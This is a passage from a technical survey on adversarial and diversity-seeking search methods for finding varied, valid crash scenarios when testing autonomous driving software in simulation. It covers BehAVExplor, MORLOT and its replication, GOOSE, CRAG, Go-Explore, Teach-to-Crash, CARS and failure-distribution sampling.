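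MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing, in about a third as many behaviour clusters.

### Diversity of the ego vehicle's behaviour

*BehAVExplor* is a fuzzer that looks for new behaviour by the ego vehicle rather than new traffic. After each test, it compares the ego vehicle's sequence of driving states with the stored sequences, using the distance described earlier. If a scenario does not produce a failure, the fuzzer keeps it when the nearest stored sequence is more than 0.4 away, or when it came closer to a violation than the scenario it was made from. The first condition is novelty search with k = 1 and a threshold instead of a bonus.

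The search puts failures in a separate list and does not compare later tests with them. It therefore collects varied starting points for further changes, which are expected to lead to varied failures.

The researchers tested Baidu's Apollo software in four situations, running each method five times for 12 hours in each situation. Violations included collisions, crossing illegal lines and not reaching the destination. The researchers sorted them into kinds by hand. Over all runs, *BehAVExplor* found 16 unique violations, compared with 12 for AV-Fuzzer, 10 for random testing and 8 for SAMOTA, which uses learned models to predict test outcomes. Half of the 16 were collisions. *BehAVExplor* found everything the other methods did, plus two kinds of collision that they all missed. In one, Apollo stopped for an approaching car during a left turn, then set off again and hit it. In the other, Apollo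 changed lanes without slowing for a car close by in the target lane.

The averages per run show how much of this came from the diversity rule:

| Unique violations per run | Straight on | Left turn | Lane following | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 6.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| *BehAVExplor* without diversity | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| *BehAVExplor* | 9.4 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

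Without the diversity rule, the method found fewer kinds of violation than random testing in all four situations, although it found far more violations. This comparison is stronger evidence than the crosswalk experiment because it covers several situations, repeats the runs, and changes only one part of the method. Its main weakness is that the researchers who developed the method also sorted the violations. They also gave Apollo perfect information about its surroundings, so the tests could not reveal perception faults.

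### When the reward changes during training

The same crash earns less each time it enters the archive, so the adversary trains on a reward that keeps changing. A network that estimates future reward may still predict the old bonus for an attack that no longer earns it. In tree search, the estimated value of a branch averages old and new rewards. The adversary may also lose earlier attacks as it learns new ones, so the final policy may produce only the latest. A tester should therefore save failures throughout training instead of sampling them from the finished adversary.

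Freezing the archive while the adversary trains, then adding the new failures before the next round, can reduce the problem. Another option is to compare episodes only with others in the same batch. *MAPLE* (2026) does this to prevent mode collapse in a driving policy. It summarizes each simulated drive with eight measures, such as average acceleration and minimum time to collision, and rewards the average distance between drives in the batch. The reward then no longer depends on a growing archive, but the program keeps no record of earlier batches, so an adversary could return to an old attack and earn the bonus again.

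A curiosity bonus usually shrinks over time, so the ordinary reward gradually has more influence on training. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* scales each prediction error against a moving average of recent ones. The same scaling could keep a curiosity bonus at a steady size, but late in training it would also magnify small, unimportant differences.

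### When the variety is irrelevant

An adversary can earn a distance bonus by changing something that has no effect on the crash. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a vehicle in the opposite lane that the ego vehicle never reacts to. Moving it changes the scenario but reveals nothing new. Comparing only the ego vehicle's actions, however, can miss important differences between scenarios. Changing into an empty lane is the same action as changing into an occupied one, but only the second is dangerous.

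To address this, their method estimates which parts of the scene caused the ego vehicle's action, and which combinations of scene and action caused the violation. A test counts as new if these causal links differ from those of earlier tests. The search also concentrates its changes on the most influential vehicles. On Apollo, the method scored 98.4 for diversity of violations on average, against 42.4 for the best of three other methods, and needed 32.1 scenarios instead of 71.5 to find the first critical one. The diversity score uses the same causal links that the search tries to vary, so it favours this method. The comparison also left out *BehAVExplor*, so it does not show whether causal links work better than ego behaviour alone.

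Which differences between drives matter depends on the purpose. *ExploreVLA* (2026), which trains a driving policy, altered either the speed or the direction of recorded drives in 1,000 scenes. Plain distance between paths was larger for the speed changes, but a bonus for uncertain predictions was larger for the direction changes. The paper regards the bonus's ranking as correct, because a faster drive along the same path is hardly new behaviour. But a tester may care about speed, since a policy that brakes in time at 40 km/h can still hit the same obstacle at 60 km/h.

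### When failures become rarer or milder

Searching for unusual scenarios leaves less time to search for dangerous ones. In the left-turn tests, *BehAVExplor* found 78.0 violations per run with its diversity rule and 87.8 without it. The paper also cites correlations of −0.22 to −0.28 between its violation score and behavioural distance as evidence of this conflict. However, a lower score means that a scenario is closer to a violation, so if the researchers used the score unchanged, a negative correlation would mean that more behaviourally distant scenarios tended to be closer to violations. The comparison with and without the rule is better evidence.

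*BehAVExplor* remedies this by giving each stored scenario an energy value, which determines how often the search selects it. Energy rises when changed versions of the scenario fail or come closer to failing, and drops slightly with every selection. The search makes small changes to speeds and positions in high-energy scenarios, and gives the other vehicles new routes in low-energy ones. In lane following, using energy increased violations per run from 39.4 to 50.2. It added at most 0.8 unique violations in any of the four situations, so it mainly recovers the total number of violations.

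Neither energy nor a distance bonus makes an individual crash more severe. A light scrape earns as much reward as an equally new high-speed impact. The tester can add impact speed to the reward, or use a grid archive, which keeps the worst failure in each cell.

### How large to make the bonus

The bonus has to outweigh the difference in ordinary reward between two attacks. Suppose again that attack A pays 1.0 and attack B pays 0.9. A failure also earns b times the share of the archive that holds the other kind. If the adversary always chooses the attack that currently pays more, B's share of the archive settles at

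½(1 − 0.1/b).

With b = 0.05 the formula is negative, so the adversary never uses B. With b = 0.2, B makes up 25 percent of the archive, and with b = 1 it makes up 45 percent. But a large bonus also rewards contrived crashes. With b = 2, A and B each earn about 1.95 once their shares have settled, while a far-fetched attack with an ordinary reward of 0.2 would earn 2.2 if it differed completely from both.

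The tester does not know the gaps in reward beforehand, and published settings offer little help. Corso and colleagues do not report the γ they used. In CureFuzz the curiosity term is exponential, so raising βi from 1 to 3 increases it from 2.7 to 20. A threshold such as the one in *BehAVExplor* removes the need for a bonus weight, but it also has to be set, and the researchers chose 0.4 by looking at a few sample scenarios.

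*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* makes this choice more systematically. Its search uses a distance threshold to determine which tests enter the archive. The researchers set the threshold at 4.5 by checking how much of a grid of test features the search covered. That figure applies only to their distance measure and road tests, so a tester would have to repeat the procedure for another system. A short pilot with several weights or thresholds can do this if the tester counts the valid failure modes each setting finds, because a setting that spreads the tests out may still find few failures. The tester can also combine the failures from all the pilot runs in one archive and include them in the final result, since a small weight is more likely to find plausible crashes and a large one is more likely to find unfamiliar ones.

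## Giving the adversary different targets and starting points

A tester can direct how the adversary varies its behavior, rather than leaving that choice to the adversary as a novelty bonus does. One way is to give it a separate target for each requirement or type of collision, and another is to start it from situations it would not otherwise reach. Qiu and colleagues took the first approach with a reward for right-lane-change crashes, which exposed a weakness that their general reward had missed. Other methods' success rates in hitting their targets range from less than 1 percent to about 73 percent of attempts.

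### One objective for each requirement

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, present MORLOT, which looks for violations of six requirements in a single search. They used it to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data, in the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle must stay in its lane, obey traffic lights, reach its destination in time, and avoid other vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects such as traffic signs. The adversary controls the car in front, a pedestrian, the weather and the lighting. At each step it makes one of 17 small changes, such as slightly increasing the throttle of the car in front.

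MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state. There is one table per requirement, and each step goes as follows:

1. The program looks at the requirements that the ego vehicle has not yet violated and picks the one with the highest reward after the last action. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance from a violation, so the program picks the requirement that seems closest to failing.
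2. It takes the best action from that requirement's table, or occasionally a random action.
3. The simulator carries out the action, and the program updates all six tables.
4. If the ego vehicle violates a requirement, the program stores the scenario and stops pursuing that requirement.

The archive keeps only the shortest scenario for each of the six requirements, so a search returns at most six failures. If the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian in two different ways, the archive keeps only the shorter scenario.

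MORLOT was designed to avoid splitting the simulation budget evenly across requirements, because an even split wastes time on those that no attack can violate. In ten four-hour runs on each of three routes, it caused violations of significantly more requirements than random testing or two evolutionary searches. The largest difference was in collisions with the car in front, which MORLOT caused in 22 of its 30 runs and random testing never caused.

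### The replication

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, traced this difference to how the program detected collisions. With the published code's default setting, random testing registered a collision only if the measured distance between two objects fell to zero, but in most actual collisions it came close to zero without reaching it. MORLOT also used the simulator's collision sensor, and its program set the distance to zero whenever the sensor registered a hit.

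Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times per route, with and without the sensor for random testing. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensor | Random testing without sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same collision detection, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Both violated two to four of the six requirements per run. Random testing with the sensor also hit the car in front about as often as MORLOT did. On the left-turn route, for example, it did so 9.20 times per run, compared with 9.60 for MORLOT.

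Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. A Q-table helps only if the search returns to earlier states. Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding positions and speeds to make this more likely, but the code built each state from 19 unrounded values. As a result, almost every state was new, and the tables grew nearly in proportion to the number of steps.

The rule for choosing a requirement also failed. After violating the easy ones, MORLOT switched to collisions with fixed objects because the average reward for that requirement was high (6.8, against 1.7 for leaving the lane). But a high reward didn't mean a collision was likely, since a car can pass close to many signs without hitting one. Neither method caused such a collision in any run, so MORLOT wasted the rest of its budget on a target it never reached, which it was designed to avoid. It would be safer to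 drop a target after a set number of episodes without progress and return to it only after the others have had their share of the budget.

A count of violated requirements can also overstate variety. Giamattei and colleagues observed that most collisions with the car in front also involved a lane violation, so one event could count as two violations.

### What a single target gained and lost

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tables with a deep Q-network, the type of neural network used in *Dynasto*, which can treat similar states alike. Its only target was a collision with the car in front. Over 20 four-hour runs per route, the network caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route. Q-learning with the same single target did no better than random testing on any route, so the improvement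 came from the network and not from the narrower target alone.

The left-turn result is another example of a misleading distance reward. The network learned to bring the two cars closer together, which earned a reward at every step but rarely led to a crash on that route. Random testing did well there because an obstacle lay straight ahead of the car in front. Only 4 of the 17 actions affect that car's movement, and their effects tend to cancel out when chosen at random, so the car mostly drove straight into the obstacle and blocked the lane.

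The network found more collisions but a narrower range of failures. It did not search for violations of the other five requirements, and its collisions were much alike. On the two routes where it did well, it learned to steer the car in front into obstacles on the right, leaving the back of the car in the ego vehicle's lane. TransFuser then hit the stationary car.

Training one network per requirement would restore some of the range of failures found. At four hours each, six networks would take 24 hours per repetition, and the one aimed at fixed objects might find nothing. Each network could still collapse onto a single way of violating its requirement.

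### A policy that takes the target as input

A tester can train one adversary to pursue many targets, instead of a separate one for each, by making the target part of its input. This kind of adversary, called a goal-conditioned policy, receives the current state and a description of the desired result.

*GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) applies this to three kinds of scenario based on UN Regulation 157: a car ahead brakes, a car cuts in, or a car leaves the lane and exposes another vehicle in front of it. The adversary edits its car's whole path instead of driving step by step. The path is a smooth curve that depends on five control points, and the adversary can move each point along or across the lane and change how strongly the point pulls on the curve. After each edit, the simulator runs the full ten-second scenario, with the driving policy under test reacting. One attempt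 can take up to 200 edits, and therefore 200 simulations.

The goal is a short list of numbers. For a cut-in, it is

(0 m, 8 m/s², 0.7 rad, 0.5 rad).

The first number specifies contact with the ego vehicle. The second limits the adversary's acceleration or braking, and the third limits its steering angle to 40°. The last limits the angle between the cars at impact to 29°, to prevent the adversary from simply ramming the ego vehicle. When the adversary leaves the lane, the goal is instead a collision between the ego vehicle and the car this exposes, and the adversary must stay at least 0.25 metres from everyone else.

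The adversary receives −1 after every edit until the scenario meets the whole goal, and then 0. (The published formula would give 0 as soon as the scenario met either the distance goal or the limits, so reimplementations should follow the written description.) Early in training, almost every attempt receives −1, so the adversary has nothing to learn from. Hindsight experience replay therefore stores each attempt a second time, under a goal that it did achieve. If the adversary aimed for contact and came within 6 metres, the attempt becomes a successful example of how to reach 6 metres. With replay, GOOSE learned all three kinds of scenario quickly. Without it, the same algorithm succeeded with only some random seeds.

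In principle, a tester could use such a policy to work through a long list of impact angles and distances. Ransiek and colleagues tested only one goal per kind of scenario, so the variety within each kind came from random starting positions. The driving policy they tested was the Intelligent Driver Model, which can brake but not swerve. The limit of 8 m/s² also allows emergency braking, so a crash can meet the goal and still be unavoidable.

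### Requesting a type of collision

Some recent generators take the type of collision as input. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) trained one on COLLIDE, a set of 8,586 synthetic crashes they built from recorded drives. The tester chooses one of five collision types and how long until the crash, from 4.5 to 9 seconds. The program predicts where the ego vehicle will be at that time, selects a nearby car, and predicts that car's position and angle at impact. It then fits a smooth path that takes the car there. Like Kim and Choi's COSTER, it works backwards from the impact, which avoids the errors that accumulate when a model predicts a path a few steps at a time.

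In the table, the last column multiplies the first two to give the share of requests that produced a collision of the right type.

| Requested type | Collided | Right type, if collided | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 73% | 62% | 45% |
| Opposite direction | 77% | 90% | 69% |
| Rear-end | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Junction crossing | 81% | 84% | 68% |
| Left turn across path | 90% | 76% | 68% |
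| All | 81% | 81% | 66% |

The best of three older generators, which Chen and colleagues adapted to accept the same requests, produced the right type about 17 percent of the time. The only test for "right type" was whether the angle between the cars was within 10° of the expected one. Junction crossings and left turns across the ego vehicle's path both end with the cars at about 90°, so this score does not distinguish between them.

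These figures also assume that the ego vehicle follows its recorded path. When Chen and colleagues let a planner drive it, the average collision rate fell to between 29 and 39 percent for three planners, counting collisions of any type. The rates also varied widely with the type requested. Against a planner called PDM, 76 percent of rear-end requests ended in a collision, but only 18 percent of junction-crossing requests did. If a tester requested all five types equally often, 40 percent of the collisions would come from rear-end requests. Chen and colleagues note that the planner could avoid rear-end and head-on crashes only by moving sideways, so some of those collisions may be of little use.

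*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAG, a method that turns ordinary traffic into a requested type of crash while the simulation runs. One network predicts how traffic normally moves. A second network compresses the relative position, heading and speed of two road users into five numbers, and crashes of the same type form a cluster in this compressed space. When a road user gets into a risky position, CRAG adjusts the first network in up to 30 small steps to bring its predicted movement closer to the cluster for the requested crash type.

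Lu and colleagues trained the second network on 7,000 synthetic crashes of each type. They made the one-way road crashes by combining real vehicle paths from different moments, and the intersection crashes by running a traffic model until collisions happened. Their baseline picks the most dangerous of the movements that the unadjusted traffic network predicts. The table gives percentages of all runs.

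| Requested type | Any collision, CRAG | Requested type, CRAG | Requested type, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way road, left sideswipe | 20.0 | 14.7 | 1.2 |
| One-way road, right sideswipe | 15.0 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| One-way road, front impact | 7.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Intersection, left sideswipe | 16.0 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Intersection, right sideswipe | 11.3 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Intersection, front impact | 19.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

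CRAG was much better than the baseline at producing sideswipes. But in runs targeting front impacts on the one-way road, it produced fewer of them than the baseline, and 92 percent of the collisions were of another type. At the intersection, just over half of the collisions matched the requested type when it was a right sideswipe, and fewer than half did for every other type.

CRAG's rates are not directly comparable with those for COLLIDE's recorded drives, because the ego vehicle can react in CRAG's simulations. A low rate can also be acceptable if each simulation takes little compute. At these rates, ten left sideswipes on the one-way road would take about 70 runs, but ten front impacts would take about 1,700. A tester should count the collision types that occurred, not the types requested. If a requested type does not occur, the driving policy may cope well with that type of attack, but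 the generator may equally be bad at producing it.

### Restarting from stored points

A search can also find different failures by starting in different places, as *Dynasto* did with its genetic search over starting conditions. Go-Explore, an algorithm first used on hard video games, restarts from the middle of earlier episodes. Koren and Kochenderfer modified it for adaptive stress testing.

The program keeps a pool of points it has reached, each with the list of actions that led there. For each new episode, it selects a point, replays those actions, and continues with random ones. It adds any new point to the pool. If it reaches a known point with a better score or in fewer steps, it replaces the stored list of actions with the new one. Replaying works only if the simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way.

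The program prefers points that it has rarely used. It multiplies each point's estimated future reward by approximately

1 + 0.1/√(times chosen + 0.001) + 0.3/√(times seen).

This value is about 4.5 for a point that the search has seen once and never chosen, and 1.04 for a point that it has seen 100 times and chosen 100 times. If both have the same estimated reward, the program is about four times as likely to restart from the first point.

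Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and a neural-network adversary at the crosswalk, using the harder 6-metre start and no reward for getting close. When they divided the five-second episode into 50 steps, tree search and Go-Explore both found crashes, with tree search finding the more likely one, but the neural network found none. With 100 steps, only Go-Explore found a crash. Restarting therefore helped most when a crash depended on a long sequence of actions.

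The experiment measured how likely the crashes were but not how many kinds there were. This version may also limit variety through the way it stores points. It treats two points as the same if they occur at the same time step after a similar action, whatever happened before. A point where a pedestrian has stopped in the road and one where the pedestrian is still on the kerb could therefore share an entry, and the program would keep only one of the two histories. A tester who wants varied failures could instead define points by the road users' positions and speeds, if the simulator makes these available.

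Koren and Kochenderfer also used a second stage to improve each method's best crash. They trained a neural network to cause the crash from the last step of the stored episode, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. This made the crash more likely in every case. Because the second stage searches close to one example, a tester should run it separately for each failure mode and keep the original failures.

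### A language model that proposes scenarios

A language model can suggest scenarios that the search has not tried. In *Teach-to-Crash*, from September 2026, a small model called the Student writes scenarios in batches of ten. Each scenario sets the positions and speeds of two cars around the ego vehicle. When the search stops improving, a more capable model, the Teacher, reads the last ten results and gives the Student a new instruction, such as to have one car cut in while the other blocks the way out.

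The program calls the Teacher unless the collision rate and the time to collision over the last ten scenarios have each either reached their target (90 percent and 12 seconds) or improved by a set amount. Variety does not affect this decision, so a search that repeated one quick crash in every scenario would meet both targets and never trigger the Teacher. The prompts include a request for new scenarios, but the program does not check whether the Student complies.

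*Teach-to-Crash* compares its method with ChatScene, which uses a language model to turn written descriptions into scenarios, and PAFOT, a genetic search over the same positions around the ego vehicle. These are averages per run with the ego vehicle's target speed set to 60 mph. The collision counts for ChatScene and PAFOT are calculated from their published numbers and rates of avoidable collisions.

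| Method | Collisions | Distinct collisions | Share distinct | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teach-to-Crash* | 409 | 405 | 99% | 0.54 |
| ChatScene | about 202 | 199 | 99% | 0.52 |
| PAFOT | about 367 | 236 | 64% | 0.34 |

The novelty score compares the planned positions and speed bands of two scenarios, each with 12 entries. It equals 1 minus the ratio of shared entries to distinct entries across both scenarios. If two scenarios share 8 of their 12 entries, they have 16 distinct entries between them, so the score is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5.

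Nearly all of ChatScene's collisions were distinct too, and it found fewer distinct ones because it caused only half as many collisions. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in *Teach-to-Crash* that ChatScene "collapses onto fewer collision outcomes". PAFOT's collisions were more repetitive. Both measures use only the planned inputs, so the 405 distinct collisions may belong to far fewer failure modes.

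The Teacher's contribution is also unclear. At 60 mph, scenarios written under its guidance made up 78 percent of all scenarios and 77 percent of collisions. Guided scenarios ended in a collision 90.8 percent of the time, and unguided ones 92.6 percent. This is not a fair comparison, because the Teacher steps in only when the search has stopped improving. The researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the Teacher's effect on diversity. To do so, they would need to run the Student alone with the whole budget, then group the failures from both versions by what happened on the road. They also did not compare their method with a search that rewards diversity, such as *BehAVExplor*.

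### What a list of targets leaves out

A list of targets directs the search only towards scenarios the tester has thought of. Ransiek and colleagues point out that testers may not know all the critical scenarios in advance, and that the safety standard ISO 21448 requires developers to minimize the risk from unknown ones. In Humeniuk and colleagues' tests, one driving policy copied the adversary's lane change and hit the adversary from the side. A tester who had listed only cut-ins and sudden braking would have had no target for that crash.

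The breadth of the targets matters too. MORLOT's requirement not to hit another vehicle covers every kind of vehicle collision, including ones nobody expected, but the search can violate it with only one kind. Requesting five collision types prevents the search from stopping at one, but it leaves out pedestrians and fixed objects. A language model can make the list longer, but only within its required format. The Student in *Teach-to-Crash* can place two cars in eight positions around the ego vehicle, so it cannot propose a pedestrian or a third car.

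A tester can reduce this problem by reserving part of the simulation budget for a search without targets, such as one with a novelty bonus. It also helps to keep the failures that missed their target, because they may include failure modes that were not on the list. In CRAG's one-way-road runs aimed at front impacts, more than nine in ten collisions missed the target.

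## Giving one adversary several attacks at once

Besides changing the adversary's reward, targets or starting points, a tester can change the kind of policy the adversary uses. A multimodal policy, whose action distribution can have several separate peaks, lets the adversary pass the ego vehicle on the left in one episode and on the right in the next. But an adversary capable of both attacks may still lose one during training, so the training objective matters as much as the kind of policy.

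### Fitting one Gaussian to two attacks

Suppose an adversary coming up behind the ego vehicle can cause a valid failure by passing on either side and then cutting in. Ideally, it would pass about 3 metres to the left in half of the episodes and about 3 metres to the right in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres on each side. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it either leaves out one side or, if it is wide enough to reach both, has its peak directly behind the ego vehicle.

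Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution q fits a target p, and it has two directions:

- The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) over samples from the target. It is large when q almost never does something that is common in the target.
- The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. It is large when q often does something that is rare in the target.

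| Gaussian | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Right side only (mean 3 m, standard deviation 0.5 m) | 35.3 | 0.7 |
| Both sides (mean 0 m, standard deviation 3.04 m) | 1.1 | 5.8 |

Minimizing the reverse divergence therefore fits a Gaussian to one peak, while minimizing the forward divergence gives a wide Gaussian that covers both. The wide Gaussian is not much use to a tester, because in 49 percent of episodes it puts the adversary less than 2 metres to either side. If both cars are 2 metres wide, the adversary then runs into the back of the ego vehicle, which is an invalid crash.

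A policy with two peaks can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero, but it still matters which one is minimized during training. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimizes a reverse divergence using only the adversary's own episodes, which contain no evidence about attacks it never tries. Minimizing the forward divergence avoids this problem but requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes this requirement as the main obstacle to using the forward divergence. In a search for failures, those samples would be the failures the tester is still trying to find.

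### Policies with several peaks

Four kinds of policy can represent both ways of passing:

- A Gaussian mixture picks one of several Gaussians at random, using learned weights, and draws the action from it. Two Gaussians are enough for the passing example.
- A normalizing flow puts Gaussian noise through an invertible neural network. The network can send negative noise values to the left and positive ones to the right, with very little probability in between. Because the network is invertible, the program can calculate the exact probability density of any output.
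- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples in many small steps. To generate an attack, it starts from pure noise and applies these steps, and different starting noise can lead to different attacks.
- A skill-conditioned policy receives a code as an extra input, and the code stays the same for the whole episode. Code 1 might come to mean passing on the left and code 2 passing on the right. These meanings emerge in training, whereas the tester specifies the targets of a goal-conditioned policy.

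A policy that picks a new peak at every time step may steer left, then right, and end up going straight. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) point out that the noise fed to a diffusion policy changes at each step, while a strategy extends over a whole trajectory. Keeping one code for the whole episode or generating a long sequence of actions at once solves this.

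### A flow that searches where it has not yet learned

*Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to produce several kinds of dangerous scenario with one generator. Its flow-based model generates four numbers, which set the starting position and velocity of a cyclist at a junction in the CARLA simulator. The cyclist then rides at constant speed while the ego vehicle, controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, follows a given route. The generator cannot react during the episode, so all its variety comes from the starting conditions.

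The risk of a scenario is r = exp(−d), where d is the smallest distance between the cyclist and the ego vehicle in metres. It is 1 at zero distance, 0.37 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 3 metres. Training repeats three steps:

1. A separate sampler proposes scenarios, and the simulator returns their risk.
2. The flow learns to make these scenarios probable, giving each one the weight w = r + βq. Here q measures how common the cyclist's position and velocity are in recorded traffic, and β sets how much that counts.
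3. The sampler moves towards scenarios with a higher exploration value, c = r − γp, where p is the probability density that the flow already gives to the scenario.

In step 2, the program maximizes the average of w·log p, which amounts to minimizing a forward divergence. The best possible flow has a density proportional to w times the sampler's density, so it covers every risky region the sampler visits but cannot learn about a region the sampler misses. Step 3 is meant to keep the sampler moving. With γ = 1, a region with a risk of 1 that the flow has learned to a density of 0.8 has an exploration value of 0.2. An unlearned region with a risk of 0.9 has a value of 0.9, so it is the better place to search. The simulator provides no gradients, so the sampler tries small random changes to find the direction of improvement.

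On an artificial target with four peaks, this sampler reached all four, while one that followed risk alone became trapped. The table shows the collision rates Ding and colleagues measured at the junction, over 1,000 scenarios on each of ten routes.

| Method | Simulations in training | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | – | 9% |
| Policy gradient, single Gaussian | 1,000 | 97% |
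| Policy gradient, Gaussian mixture | 1,000 | 98% |
| Flow, random sampler | 100,000 | 100% |
| Flow, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler | 1,000 | 100% |
| Flow, adaptive sampler | 3,000 | 100% |

All the trained methods caused collisions almost every time, so the collision rate doesn't show which of them collapsed. The mixture trained by policy gradient collapsed, with one of its Gaussians getting nearly all the weight. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which learns only from the policy's current samples. The flow trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows gradients, also concentrated on one kind of scenario, so using a mixture or a flow was not enough to prevent collapse.

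The adaptive sampler used about 3 percent of the simulations that random sampling needed. However, Ding and colleagues judged variety from plots rather than by counting failure modes, and they decided by eye when training had settled. The sampler also searched over only four numbers, and the experiment does not show whether it would work with hundreds.

### CARS and the crashes that survive checking

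CARS, which Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, combines a mixture with a diffusion model and lets the adversary act throughout the episode. At each step, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles on 13 features, such as distance and closing speed, and picks the most threatening one as the adversary. Another vehicle takes over only after ranking first for five steps in a row, which happened in 12 to 16 percent of episodes.

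The diffusion model plans the adversary's next 20 actions, which cover two seconds, using a mixture of eight Gaussians for each action. Xiao and colleagues first trained it to generate ordinary driving, with two extra terms in the training objective that favor using all eight Gaussians and keeping their means apart. They then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning, treating each denoising step as a decision. The reward increases as the distance to the ego vehicle shrinks, both along its direction of travel and sideways, and includes a bonus for a collision and a penalty for time.

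Xiao and colleagues describe this objective as responsibility-aware, but the published reward has no term for responsibility. They determine responsibility afterwards by replaying each crash with the adversary's movements unchanged. In the replay, the ego vehicle keeps to its original path but brakes like the careful and competent driver of UN Regulation 157, with a delay of 0.75 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². If this prevents the crash, they attribute the original crash to the driving policy under test.

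In urban traffic from the nuScenes dataset, 88.7 percent of collisions (362 of 408) were attributable. With two other models of a careful driver, the figure was 79.7 and 97.1 percent, and 73.8 percent of the collisions were attributable under all three. The main reference driver can only brake, so steering might have prevented some of the collisions that were not attributable. Without retraining, 76.4 percent of the same adversary's collisions were attributable on Chinese highways and 57.5 percent at a German roundabout, where braking alone is less likely to prevent a collision.

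The table gives detailed results for the experiment described earlier, which replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian. Severity is again how hard the careful driver has to brake, and its entropy is scaled so that an even split between easy, medium and hard crashes scores 1. The number of collisions for the single Gaussian was calculated from its published percentages.

| | Mixture | Single Gaussian |
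|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 408 | about 62 |
| Attributable collisions | 362 (88.7%) | 28 (45.2%) |
| Easy / medium / hard | 129 / 207 / 26 | 2 / 16 / 10 |
| Severity entropy | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| Attributable and within all motion limits | 352 | 7 |
| Severity entropy of those | 0.796 | 0.373 |

The mixture and the single Gaussian have almost identical severity entropies, but they produced different kinds of crashes. The mixture's attributable crashes were 36 percent easy and 7 percent hard, while the single Gaussian's were 7 percent easy and 36 percent hard. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, so swapping shares between categories doesn't change it.

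The last two rows limit the adversary's acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes). Within these limits, the mixture keeps 352 of its attributable crashes (97.2 percent), while the single Gaussian keeps only 7 (25.0 percent). The single Gaussian's entropy of 0.373 means that six of those seven crashes were in one category and one was in another. Seven crashes are too few to estimate variety reliably, but the mixture clearly produced more usable crashes.

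The same filter removed even more of the crashes from other generators. SafeSim, an earlier diffusion-based generator, had 13 attributable crashes with a severity entropy of 0.628, and none of them stayed within the limits throughout. A diversity score can therefore be based entirely on crashes that testers would have to discard, so they should calculate it only after the validity and motion checks.

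The experiment is good evidence that a mixture helps an adversary produce plausible, avoidable crashes, but it did not measure how many kinds of attack the adversary found. Xiao and colleagues show six collision geometries, including a cut-in, a lane drift and a side impact, but do not report how often each occurred.

### Sampling from the distribution of failures

A search can also aim to reproduce all failures in proportion to their likelihood, without maximizing a reward. If x is everything that varies in an episode and p(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic, the distribution of failures is

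p*(x) ∝ p(x) if x ends in a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, while a sampler draws from the whole distribution of failures. If passing on the left accounts for 75 percent of the failure probability and passing on the right for 25 percent, a correct sampler returns them at a ratio of three to one. The tester can exclude invalid crashes by counting only valid failures in the formula.

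Markov chain Monte Carlo is the classic method. It starts from one scenario, repeatedly proposes a change, and accepts or rejects each change by comparing the probabilities of the old and new scenarios. Over a long enough run, it visits each failure in proportion to p*. But safe scenarios have zero probability under p*, so a chain that makes small changes cannot cross the safe region between two failure modes.

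*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* addresses this by giving near misses a small probability. The log-probability falls by d²/(2ε), where d is the distance from a failure and ε is a setting. At ε = 0.1, a scenario that misses failure by 1 metre is about 150 times less probable than a failure, and a chain can sometimes pass through such scenarios. At ε = 0.01, the same scenario is about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable. A larger ε makes crossing easier, but more of the sampled scenarios are not failures.

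The paper uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs a simulator and a driving policy that provide gradients. It runs many chains from different starting points, with 20 chains of 1,000 samples each for a car approaching a pedestrian, and reports better coverage than random sampling and a gradient-free sampler. But if the chains never move between modes, the number of samples in each mode depends on where the chains started, so the tester may find several modes but can't use the samples to tell which is most likely.

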